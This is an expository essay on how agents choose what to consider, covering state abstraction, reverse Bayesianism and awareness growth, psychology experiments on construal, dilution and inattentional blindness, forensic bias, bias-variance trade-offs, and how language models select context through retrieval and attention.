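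Sometimes there is a puddle in the right cell, and entering it loses the robot 5 points. Going right is then worth −3 instead of 2, but going left is worth 9 with or without the puddle, so a robot that ignores the puddle still finds the best plan. If it learns by trial and error, its estimate for going right depends on which days it tried it, and may keep shifting as its behavior changes. But the estimate should end up between −3 and 2, well below 9.

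Treating the left and right cells as the same makes the robot choose the wrong first move, even though its best action from either cell is to go up. The merged cells share one value, somewhere between 2 and 10, depending on how much weight each gets. Going left loses 1 point and going right loses none, so right always looks better by exactly 1 point. The robot goes right and earns 2, whether it calculates a plan from the merged model or learns values from experience. The merged description can still express the best plan, "left, then up", and a program that tried out whole plans could find it.

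More generally, an agent can safely merge situations for planning if they share a best action and that action has the same value in each. If they share only the best action, merging them can hide the difference between a good route and a bad one.

As with expected utility, somebody has to solve the problem before applying most of these tests. The robot's designers can rule out the light without solving the problem, but they still need to know how the moves and rewards work. An abstraction therefore saves the most effort when an agent can reuse it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures this benefit by comparing how long a learner takes to solve a new task with and without what it learned on an earlier one.

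An abstraction that was safe for one task may not be safe to reuse for the next. If the reward at the office drops to 1 point, going left is worth 0, so the robot should go right on dry days and left on wet ones. The puddle now affects which way the robot should go, but the robot has learned to ignore it.

### Merging what is merely similar

Outside toy problems, hardly any two situations match exactly. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies abstractions that merge situations that are only similar. If the kitchen were worth 8.8 points, the left and right cells would differ by 1.2. With the two cells merged, the robot would still go to the right. It would earn slightly less, 8.8 points instead of 9, but have a simpler problem to solve.

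There is a limit to how much an agent can lose in this way. Suppose it merges situations only if the value of each action differs by at most ε between them. If it then plans with the merged model, the value it loses is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for each step it has to wait. The fraction 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. It appears twice because errors in later values feed into earlier ones, and because the agent can act on a wrong value at every step. The factor of 2 is there because the agent can overrate one action while underrating another.

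The guarantee can be weak. If γ is 0.9 and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, an agent can earn at most 10 points. With an ε of 0.01, it loses at most 2 points. With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 20, which guarantees nothing because the agent can't lose more than 10. The actual loss may be far smaller than the limit, since the formula covers the worst case.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

Guarantees about merging don't help if the agent's list of states leaves something out. An agent is unaware of a possibility if the possibility is missing from its list, which is different from listing it with a probability of zero. Suppose a doctor has considered whether the man has plague and has ruled it out. Her probabilities stay where they are if you mention plague. But if she has never thought of a fish bone, mentioning one may change her probabilities at once, even though you have given her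 no evidence that he swallowed one.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't correct either mistake. When the doctor learns *E*, her new probability for *A* is

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}$$

If she gave *A* a probability of zero, the top of the fraction is zero, so *A* stays at zero whatever she learns. If she is unaware of *A*, she has nothing to put into the formula. After any update, the states she started with still have a total probability of 1, which leaves nothing for a new one. (Researchers dispute whether a computer program could ever add a truly new state by itself.)

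Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that the set of states a Bayesian considers possible can only shrink, as new information rules states out, while in real life it also grows. When Columbus set out for India, he had presumably considered sinking, turning back and arriving, but he could not have considered finding a new continent.

Their theory builds states from the options and outcomes an agent can conceive of. Each state specifies the outcome of every option, so two options and two outcomes give four states. If the agent thinks of a third outcome, there are nine states, five of which it could not have described before. If it thinks of a third option instead, there are eight, because each of the original four splits in two.

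An agent can also discover a connection it had taken to be impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, but they did not imagine that one could lead to the other. Karni and Vierø treat such a discovery as giving a positive probability to states that previously had probability zero.

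### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose that when an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of its old states should stay the same. If *P* is the agent's probability before the discovery and *P*<sup>+</sup> its probability afterwards, then for any two old states *s* and *t*,

$$\frac{P^+(s)}{P^+(t)}=\frac{P(s)}{P(t)}$$

Suppose the doctor, still using her original two-column table, thinks of the fish bone and gives it a probability of 0.1. Under this rule, the probability of streptococcus falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and that of a virus from 0.7 to 0.63, so their ratio stays at 3 to 7. If she then looks and finds no bone, conditionalisation returns the two figures to 0.3 and 0.7, which is why the name "reverse Bayesianism" fits.

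The rule assumes that a discovery doesn't change the agent's preferences between options when only the old states are considered. If neither the antibiotic nor waiting helps a man with a fish bone in his throat, and both are worth 0 in that case, prescribing is now worth 64.8 and waiting 63. The antibiotic is still ahead, but the doctor now has a reason to look for a bone. If looking would show whether there is one, and finding and removing it is worth 100, then looking is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, compared with nothing in her old table.

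The rule doesn't supply the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that the Bayesian model doesn't explain where an agent's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't give the doctor the number she most needs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory to cover discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

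Keeping the ratio seems sensible in the doctor's case, because thinking of a fish bone gives her no reason to favour streptococcus over a virus. In other cases, Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the ratio can rationally change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had not considered. If you had thought an affair four times as likely as a warm friendship, you might now think the two equally likely.

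In that case, you learned of a possibility outside your old ones, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. Ratios can also change through refinement, in which you only divide the old possibilities more finely. Suppose your local cinema shows one foreign film each evening, and you think a thriller and a comedy equally likely. You then realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. Because you consider the owner simple-minded, you are 80% sure that the language is easy. You also think that 75% of easy films and 25% of difficult ones are thrillers, so your probability for a thriller rises from 50% to 65%.

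A defender of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" was a different proposition before you thought of the party, so no ratio between the same two propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less useful, because to you the suspicion is the same as before. A defender could also say that the cinema-goer is merely correcting careless reasoning, since you knew about the owner all along. But it hadn't occurred to you that language could vary in difficulty, and without that idea you couldn't infer the genre from the owner's tastes.

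A better reply is that you first become aware of the party and keep your ratios, then immediately revise your probabilities as you would after learning something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps that could justify the revision. That objection may be too strict, since people often grasp an idea a moment before they see what follows from it. But if the reply succeeds, the rule governs only the first step, and your final beliefs depend on a revision the rule doesn't cover.

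Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, in response to cases devised by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, recounts one of them. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "it is Bob" and "it is a tenant" each have a probability of one-half. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep all the ratios between your probabilities, the two statements must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability that the singer is the other tenant. Roussos argues that we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how the probabilities should change. This fits the case well, because "a tenant" used to cover one person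 and now covers two.

Pettigrew adds a case in which the ratios depend only on how many categories you have. You think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, because you have no information about how common each is. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, and you give each of the four positions a probability of one-quarter. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $3.50 if Jan is a conservative. You would expect to gain about 17 cents with three categories and lose about 12 cents with four. If you really had no information except the list of categories, it is hard to say why the shorter list should have priority, even though it seems strange that a new word for a kind of liberal should change how you bet on conservatives.

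Philosophers have several arguments that an agent who learns new evidence should update by conditionalisation. Pettigrew tries to extend these arguments to growing awareness and finds that they support different conclusions. Some arguments place no constraint on the new probabilities, some place a modest one, and others place one that he considers implausibly strict. He concludes that reason constrains us much less when we think of something new than when we learn that something is true.

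Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion by considering a weaker rule, on which your old probabilities should stay the same if you suppose that one of the old possibilities is true. This rule would allow some of the changes caused by expansion, but for refinement it is equivalent to reverse Bayesianism, so the film is a counterexample to both. They think there is no general boundary between the beliefs that a new possibility affects and those it doesn't. Fodor similarly claimed that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Steele and Stefánsson still think that reverse Bayesianism usefully describes cases in which the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. The doctor therefore has to judge whether the new possibility is relevant to that comparison before using reverse Bayesianism.

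### Preparing for what is not on the list

An agent can suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. As a precaution, it can add a "something else" state, which philosophers call a catch-all. If it then learns of the fish bone, it can divide the catch-all's probability without taking any from the other states. Many philosophers object that nobody could have grounds for giving the catch-all any particular probability. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt whether the agent can make sense of the catch-all. "Everything not on my list" seems to mean the rest of some complete set of possibilities, and the agent doesn't have access to that set.

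In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that you can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry, you may reasonably think it is probably something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many once-successful theories have failed may expect the true theory to be one nobody has formulated yet. Possibilities you *can* describe may be no easier to assess. If you have never talked to your friend about novels or poetry, you may have no idea which is more likely.

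De Canson seems right that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, and past surprises are one basis for it. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the probability depends on how often the agent's awareness has proved limited before. If one in twenty of the doctor's past patients with sore throats had something she had not considered, 5% is a sensible starting figure.

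She also needs utilities for the new column, and it isn't obvious how good it would be to give an antibiotic to a man who has "something else". Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to assign utilities to outcomes that the agent can't imagine and that may not exist. In practice, the doctor could look at how patients with "something else" fared in the past. She could then allow for surprises of about the usual frequency and severity, but the catch-all would give her no reason to ask about fish.

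An agent that suspects it is missing something can also prefer options that have worked many times or can't go very badly wrong. This makes sense when the agent's model is visibly failing, for example when a patient's symptoms fit none of the illnesses on the list. But a precaution can have unforeseen effects of its own, as the bowls of water in Panama did. Someone who imagines unknown disasters only when considering a new treatment will always find a reason to keep the old one, however dangerous it is.

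It can be more useful to keep options open. Suppose the doctor, using her original table, thinks there is a 10% chance that something not in it will come to light in the next few days. Suppose also that not having prescribed would then be worth 30 points, because an antibiotic can make later tests harder to interpret. This adds 3 points to waiting, which now beats prescribing by 73 to 72. She needs some idea of how often such things happen and how much it helps to be able to respond, but she doesn't have to know what might come to light.

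This adjustment would be a mistake in a small world that contained everything, because the agent would already have planned for every contingency, and each option's expected utility would include the benefit of being able to respond. The extra points are justified only because the list is incomplete. Keeping options open can also do harm, since a patient with a streptococcus gets no treatment while the doctor waits. It helps only if she will recognise something new when it appears. She gains little by asking the man to come back in a week if she then checks him only for streptococcus.

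## How people select what to consider, and where they go wrong

The doctor was given her small world as a table, but people usually make their own within seconds whenever they plan. Psychologists have started to measure what they include.

### Choosing what to plan around

Suppose you want to drag a coffee table across your living room. You could consider what happens when you pull the table, and also what happens if you back into the couch. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the set of such facts that you take into account your construal of the task. They propose that people choose the construal that best balances usefulness against complexity, a theory they call value-guided construal. The value of a construal *c* is

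$$VOR(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

The last term is the number of facts in the construal, which represents the effort of thinking about them. The plan π<sub>c</sub> is the one that looks best to someone who considers only those facts, and *U* is how well that plan works in the real room. If you ignore the couch, you may trip over it while following a plan that looked faultless.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a computer screen. Participants moved a dot to a goal, around a central wall and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. The theory subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle the person thinks about. It is therefore worth considering an obstacle that would waste five steps if overlooked, but not one in a corner that no sensible route goes near.

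In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one by one and asked how aware the person had been of each. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should consider. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness was about 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction.

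People might simply remember the obstacles they passed, so a second set of mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for planning it. For example, an obstacle may block a short cut, and someone who notices this never goes near it. The researchers showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which had been in the maze. Their accuracy and confidence both followed the theory's predictions.

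Two further groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had planned. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered, and the theory accounted for some of the rest. In another version, participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. They uncovered the relevant obstacles more often and looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also tested ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. Value-guided construal was one of the two best single predictors on all nine of their measures.

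This is good evidence that people's attention follows relevance in such a task, but the theory doesn't explain how they do this. To work out its predictions, a computer had to solve each maze for all 128 possible sets of obstacles, which is far more work than solving the complete maze once. Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people do the same, and they leave the question of how people actually do it to future research. Their participants could also see every obstacle on the screen, whereas a doctor has to think of the fish bone herself.

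### What comes to mind first

*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on how people come up with possible actions. It concludes that people by default consider actions that are likely to occur and *generally* valuable, which may not be the ones that are valuable now. If amoxicillin has been the right drug for most of a doctor's patients, it will probably come to mind for the next patient, even if that patient is allergic to it.

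Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested this idea in nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people, published in 2021. Options that had done well in the past came to mind more readily, even when past success was irrelevant to the question. People then compared the few options they had thought of by the standard that did apply. On this account, the doctor thinks of amoxicillin because it usually works, remembers the allergy, and chooses something else.

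An agent may be able to estimate the value of a thought before having it by drawing on a rough memory of how useful similar thoughts have been. It then doesn't need to calculate what the thought would be worth in the current situation. This shortcut fails when the best option is one that has rarely been good in the past.

### Leaving out a possible cause

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, study how much a person loses by leaving a possible cause out of a model. They call the difficulty of choosing which causes to include the causal frame problem. In their example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and you wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. She probably does if she is going cycling, but she may be wearing the gloves because she has lost her usual pair.

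Suppose that going cycling and losing her usual gloves each have a probability of 0.5, and that either would certainly make her wear the cycling gloves. If she is wearing them, the probability that she has her bicycle is about 67%, with a small allowance for other explanations. Someone who never considers that she may have lost her usual gloves would put it at about 95%. That is a large error, but "yes" is still the better guess if the only decision is whether to guess that she has the bicycle, so the possibility of lost gloves is evidentially relevant but not relevant to this decision.

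Icard and Goodman find that the smaller model can even do better than the full one. They imagine someone who guesses at random in proportion to their beliefs, saying "yes" 67% of the time if they think the probability is 67%. This person is right 56% of the time with the full model and 66% with the smaller one. The smaller model does better only because its overconfidence makes up for a poor way of guessing. Anyone who always gave the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either model. Leaving out the gloves lowered the random guesser's success rate by about 2.4 percentage points on average, across more than seven million combinations of probabilities, so thinking of the gloves is worthwhile only if it takes very little effort.

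In experiments that Icard and Goodman discuss, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect but consider them when they diagnose a cause. For example, someone predicting whether a man with a streptococcal infection will have a fever may forget that he could also have flu, and so underestimate the probability of a fever. Someone looking for the cause of the fever does think of flu.

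This pattern makes sense if people save effort where omissions matter less. If you diagnose a fever while ignoring every cause but one, you become nearly certain of that one. Icard and Goodman found that the simplified probabilities differed from the right ones by an average of 0.36 bits for prediction. For diagnosis the average was 1.74 bits, even after they allowed a 1% chance that the effect would occur without any listed cause. The result was less clear when they measured the loss by how often a guess is right, because with some probabilities the omission did more harm in prediction than in diagnosis.

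### A new model for each question

In the accounts so far, a person starts with a full model and cuts it down. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead build a small model from their background knowledge each time they face a new question. In the paper's computer version of this idea, a language model writes down in plain English what might matter and turns it into a short probabilistic program. A standard inference method then uses that program to answer the question.

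In one of their examples, the question concerns a tug-of-war tournament, and somebody mentions that an athlete, Ness, has just had an energy drink. The resulting program includes each athlete's strength, the effort they put into each match, and a rule that an energy drink multiplies pulling strength by 1.3. The computer simulates the tournament many times and discards the simulations in which the winners differ from the actual ones. It then estimates the athletes' strength from the remaining simulations.

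Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments about sport. In the first, 78 people read detailed descriptions of how strength, effort and results were connected. In the second, 80 people read vaguer descriptions and had to fill in the connections themselves. In the third, 20 people invented details that would change their predictions, such as an injury, and 20 others judged the matches with those details added. The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as the answers of two random halves of the participants matched each other. The same language model answering without a program matched people less closely, especially in the third experiment.

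The evidence has limits. People's answers varied a lot, the third experiment was small, and the system couldn't interpret "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers supplied a way to represent the order of events. The language model also does the selecting, so the theory describes where selection happens in the process more than how it works. In the third experiment, people had invented the new details to change a prediction. A reader who treated every detail as relevant would have done well, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can ignore details that don't matter.

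### Irrelevant details that weaken good evidence

In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley showed that people often can't ignore irrelevant details. They asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. People made confident predictions when the number was 3 or 31, but more moderate ones when they also learned facts such as how many plants he kept. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

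Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 students. To keep the extra facts irrelevant, they used only those that at least 80% of a separate group had judged useless for predicting a student's grades, such as that the student was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. They checked that the facts still seemed useless when people read them together, which rules out the kind of joint relevance that the two coins had. They also told participants that they didn't have to use everything.

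Participants who knew only how many hours a student studied predicted a grade average 0.575 points away from the norm of 3.0. Those who also read irrelevant facts predicted one only 0.315 points away. Irrelevant facts also led to less extreme judgments of how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

Some participants expected to explain their reasoning to the researchers in an interview afterwards, and this made the dilution worse. Their predictions fell from 0.62 points away from the norm to 0.11. They thought harder about the irrelevant facts and found meaning in them. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable, and would therefore get poor grades. But when the extra facts were relevant, these participants made better use of them. Expecting to justify a decision seems to reduce omission errors and increase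 intrusion errors, at least when people can't tell which facts matter.

Other researchers have found dilution in a variety of tasks, so the basic result is well established, but they disagree about what it means. People usually mention something because it is relevant. If a friend asks you to predict a student's grades and tells you that he keeps plants, you may reasonably wonder why she mentioned the plants. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, argue that the assumption that what people mention is relevant produces part of the effect. Their participants judged a product from good or bad information about it, and irrelevant information diluted their judgements, but not when they had reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

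On this explanation, participants are applying a sensible rule in a situation where the experimenter has broken it. Sperber and Wilson's account of communication suggests the same, since it holds that speaking gives a listener reason to expect something worth hearing. The explanation is a good defence of participants in the laboratory, but a weaker one of people reading a product description or listening to a lawyer's speech, because the seller or lawyer may have added the irrelevant details on purpose.

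The details may also change how well a person fits a stereotype. For example, a cheerful tennis player is a poor fit for the stereotype of someone who studies 31 hours a week. *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (Peters and Rothbart) reports two experiments in which irrelevant details could strengthen a prediction if they made the person seem more typical of the category. This is still an intrusion error, although "dilution" is the wrong name for it when the prediction gets stronger.

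Comparing predictions made with and without irrelevant details shows that the details had an influence, but not which prediction was more accurate. If people give too much weight to hours of study when they know nothing else, the irrelevant details may bring their prediction closer to the truth. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* therefore used simple visual evidence and asked people how strongly it favoured one answer over another, so that the researchers could assess each judgement separately.

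### What a fingerprint examiner should not know

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides whether the same finger made both. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two other researchers reported a test of five experienced examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague told him they were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, a fourth said that he couldn't tell, and one kept his original decision.

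The experiment was tiny, and it had no comparison group to show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Dror and David Charlton included a comparison in a second study, where six examiners each judged eight pairs of fingerprints they had seen before. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions when they heard something misleading, such as that the suspect had confessed, and 2 of 24 when they heard nothing. That difference is too small to prove much. A larger study by Hall and Player, with 70 fingerprint experts, found that the experts' conclusions did not depend on whether the crime was a murder or a forgery.

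The wider evidence does point to an effect of background information on forensic judgements. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real rape case, without the background information that the original analysts had. The original analysts had concluded that a particular suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 ruled him out and 4 found the sample inconclusive. In a 2019 review of research on forensic examiners, Cooper and Meterko found that information about the suspect or the crime had influenced judgements in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for this.

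A suspect's confession is relevant to the jury's decision, but it should not influence the fingerprint examiner's, even though it makes it more likely that the suspect left the mark. If it influences both, the court will count it twice. Suppose the prints alone double the odds that the suspect is guilty, and a confession multiplies them by four. Together they should multiply the odds by eight. If the examiner lets the confession strengthen his report, so that the report alone seems to multiply the odds by eight, jurors who then add the confession will multiply them by 32.

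Dror and colleagues recommend linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. He studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before he sees the suspect's print. He may then revise his record, within limits, but he has to document each change. Somebody else holds back facts he doesn't need for the comparison, such as a confession.

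The best evidence for the procedure documents the problem it addresses. In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark features on a latent print before and after seeing the print they were comparing it with. In 90% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features after seeing the second print. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features at that later stage.

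The suspect's print affects what examiners see in the mark, and a written record lets others notice this. But the study doesn't show that the procedure reduces false matches. Some of the changes were probably improvements, because a second print can draw attention to a real feature that was easy to miss in a smudged mark. A ban on all revision would exclude those features too, which is a reason to let examiners make changes and require them to document each one.

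### Looking straight at a gorilla

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such studies, reports that eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else.

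Later studies have had similar results. In an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 34 reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. Overlooking a gorilla is hardly a medical mistake, but a study of 50 radiologists used real findings. The radiologists were looking for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes, which are clear errors of omission.

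Hults and colleagues point out that many of these studies don't isolate inattentional blindness. When a scan contains two unexpected findings, someone who spots one may start looking for others, or may stop searching. Radiologists also know they should report anything unusual, so a breast mass isn't completely unexpected. These objections concern why the error happens, but an unreported mass endangers the patient whatever the reason.

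What people see depends heavily on what they are looking for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were looking for that kind of lesion missed all of them in an average of 4.5 patients.

A tool that helps people focus can also make them overlook more. In one study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head in which an optic nerve was in a dangerous position. With an ordinary display, 7 of 17 noticed the nerve. With a display that outlined important structures over the picture, none of 15 did, although they steered more accurately. In a later study, surgeons watched a video instead of steering, and the outlines made little difference. The extra work of using the display may therefore partly explain why people missed the nerve in the first study.

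Experience helps in some cases. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They regard this as a sign of skill, because the gorilla had almost nothing to do with matching the prints and experts have learned to filter out what doesn't help. The two results are compatible if experience teaches people to notice what tends to matter in their work, such as a gun at a traffic stop.

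Employers probably can't solve the problem by hiring people with better attention. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between how people score on standard tests of mental ability and whether they notice unexpected things. They suggest having a second person with a different goal look at the same scan. A colleague who is checking for breast disease will see the mass, though she may miss a nodule.

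### When ignoring relevant facts improves a prediction

Experts may also do well to ignore facts that *are* relevant. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people who ignore part of the evidence can make more accurate predictions, even if using all of it would take no effort. Their explanation relies on a standard result in statistics, which divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

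$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's average prediction, taken across many samples of data, is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a doctor wants to predict how long sore throats last. The true average is 7 days for smokers and 6 for everyone else, and individual patients vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 days. (These figures are invented too.) She has records of four smokers and four non-smokers. If she calculates a separate average for each group, her estimates are unbiased, but with only four patients each, they have a variance of 9/4 = 2.25. If she ignores smoking and uses one average for all eight, her estimate is biased by half a day for each group, which adds a squared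 bias of 0.25, but the variance falls to 9/8, so the total is about 1.38. Variation between individual patients adds the same error to both methods, so she predicts better by ignoring smoking.

With 100 patients in each group, the separate averages have an error of 0.09 and the single average has an error of 0.295, so she should take smoking into account. With 18 patients in each group, the two methods are equally good. Smoking affects the length of the illness by the same amount however many patients she has, but she can estimate the effect more accurately with more patients.

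Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of a rule called take-the-best in this way. To guess which of two German cities is larger, you look first at the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one has a team, you choose it and ignore everything else you know. Otherwise you go on to the next clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. On the data the methods had learned from, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best did better, at 71% to regression's 68%.

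This is consistent with Good's theorem, which says that free information can't be expected to harm an agent who uses it properly, because neither regression nor the doctor's separate averages use the information properly. With only four patients in each group, most of the difference she observes between smokers and others may be chance, but separate averages treat all of it as real. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that rules like take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with extremely strong prior assumptions. In all their simulations, the best method was one between such rules and regression, which used the extra information but gave it reduced weight.

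The doctor could likewise count only 18% of the difference she observes between the two groups. Her error would then be about 1.33, slightly lower than if she ignored smoking. But to choose that weight, she would need to know roughly how much smoking usually matters, and eight patients are too few to show this.

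## How AI systems select what to use

Unlike the doctor with her eight patients, a language model learns from trillions of words how much weight to give each piece of text in its input. But much of the selection happens before the text reaches the model.

Suppose the doctor asks an AI agent which antibiotic, if any, to give the man with the sore throat, and lets it search several thousand pages of hospital records. The agent is a language model plus software that lets the model search, use tools and save files. A fact in the records can affect the answer only if a search finds the passage containing it and the software puts that passage into the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes. A mechanism in the model called attention then determines how strongly each part of the context influences each new word. If the task runs long enough, the software also shortens the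 task's history, which may remove the fact from the context.

### How attention sets its weights

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines these vectors through a series of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the attention-based design that most language models now use.

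Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". To make sense of "it", the model needs information from "class". An attention layer supplies it in four steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which produces three new vectors called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query for "it" describes the kind of information that would help there, the key for "class" describes the kind of information that "class" offers, and the value is the information itself.
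2. It compares the query for "it" with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It divides the total by the square root of the key's length, which stops long vectors from producing extreme results. This gives each token a score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results together, and uses the sum to update the vector for "it".

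If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> its value, the last two steps are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Suppose "class" scores 2, "student" scores 1 and "chose" scores 0, leaving out the other words. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real values are long vectors, but if they were single numbers, say 10 for "class", 0 for "student" and 5 for "chose", the output would be the weighted sum, about 7.1, with most of it from "class".

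A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own tables. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. One head may link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their subjects. When a model writes text, a mask gives every later token a weight of zero so that the model can't use it.

Attention compares each token with every token before it, a little like R2D1, the robot that checked every implication for relevance. This is practical because each comparison is simple and a computer can do huge numbers of them at once. But a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, so one context can't hold everything an agent might look up.

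Softmax also gives every token some weight. If the sentence about the class came with 100 more tokens, each scoring 0, the weight on "class" would fall from 0.67 to 0.07. "Class" would need a score of about 5.3 to get back to 0.67. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the gap between scores is limited, so attention must spread out in a long enough context. That may be part of why irrelevant text distracts models.

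### What the weights have learned to favour

A head learns which tokens are relevant through training, without anyone specifying them. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts all its learned numbers, including those that produce the queries and keys, to improve its predictions. This rewards evidential relevance, with the next word as the hypothesis. If the doctor types her question in Spanish, her choice of language is strong evidence about the next word of the reply but has no bearing on whether the man needs an antibiotic.

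In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of its replies. This brings the model closer to what users want, although it can teach the model to rely on misleading cues. Training never includes a separate judgement of whether a fact could change which option is best.

A model trained to predict tokens may still be able to judge which information is relevant. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training that it only predicts tokens. To predict the last line of a good case report, for example, it helps to work out which findings support the diagnosis. Whether a particular model has learned to do this has to be tested by experiment.

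### Whether a high weight means that a token mattered

A token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value contributes almost nothing. This is a reason for caution when using the weights to judge how relevant each token is to the model's output.

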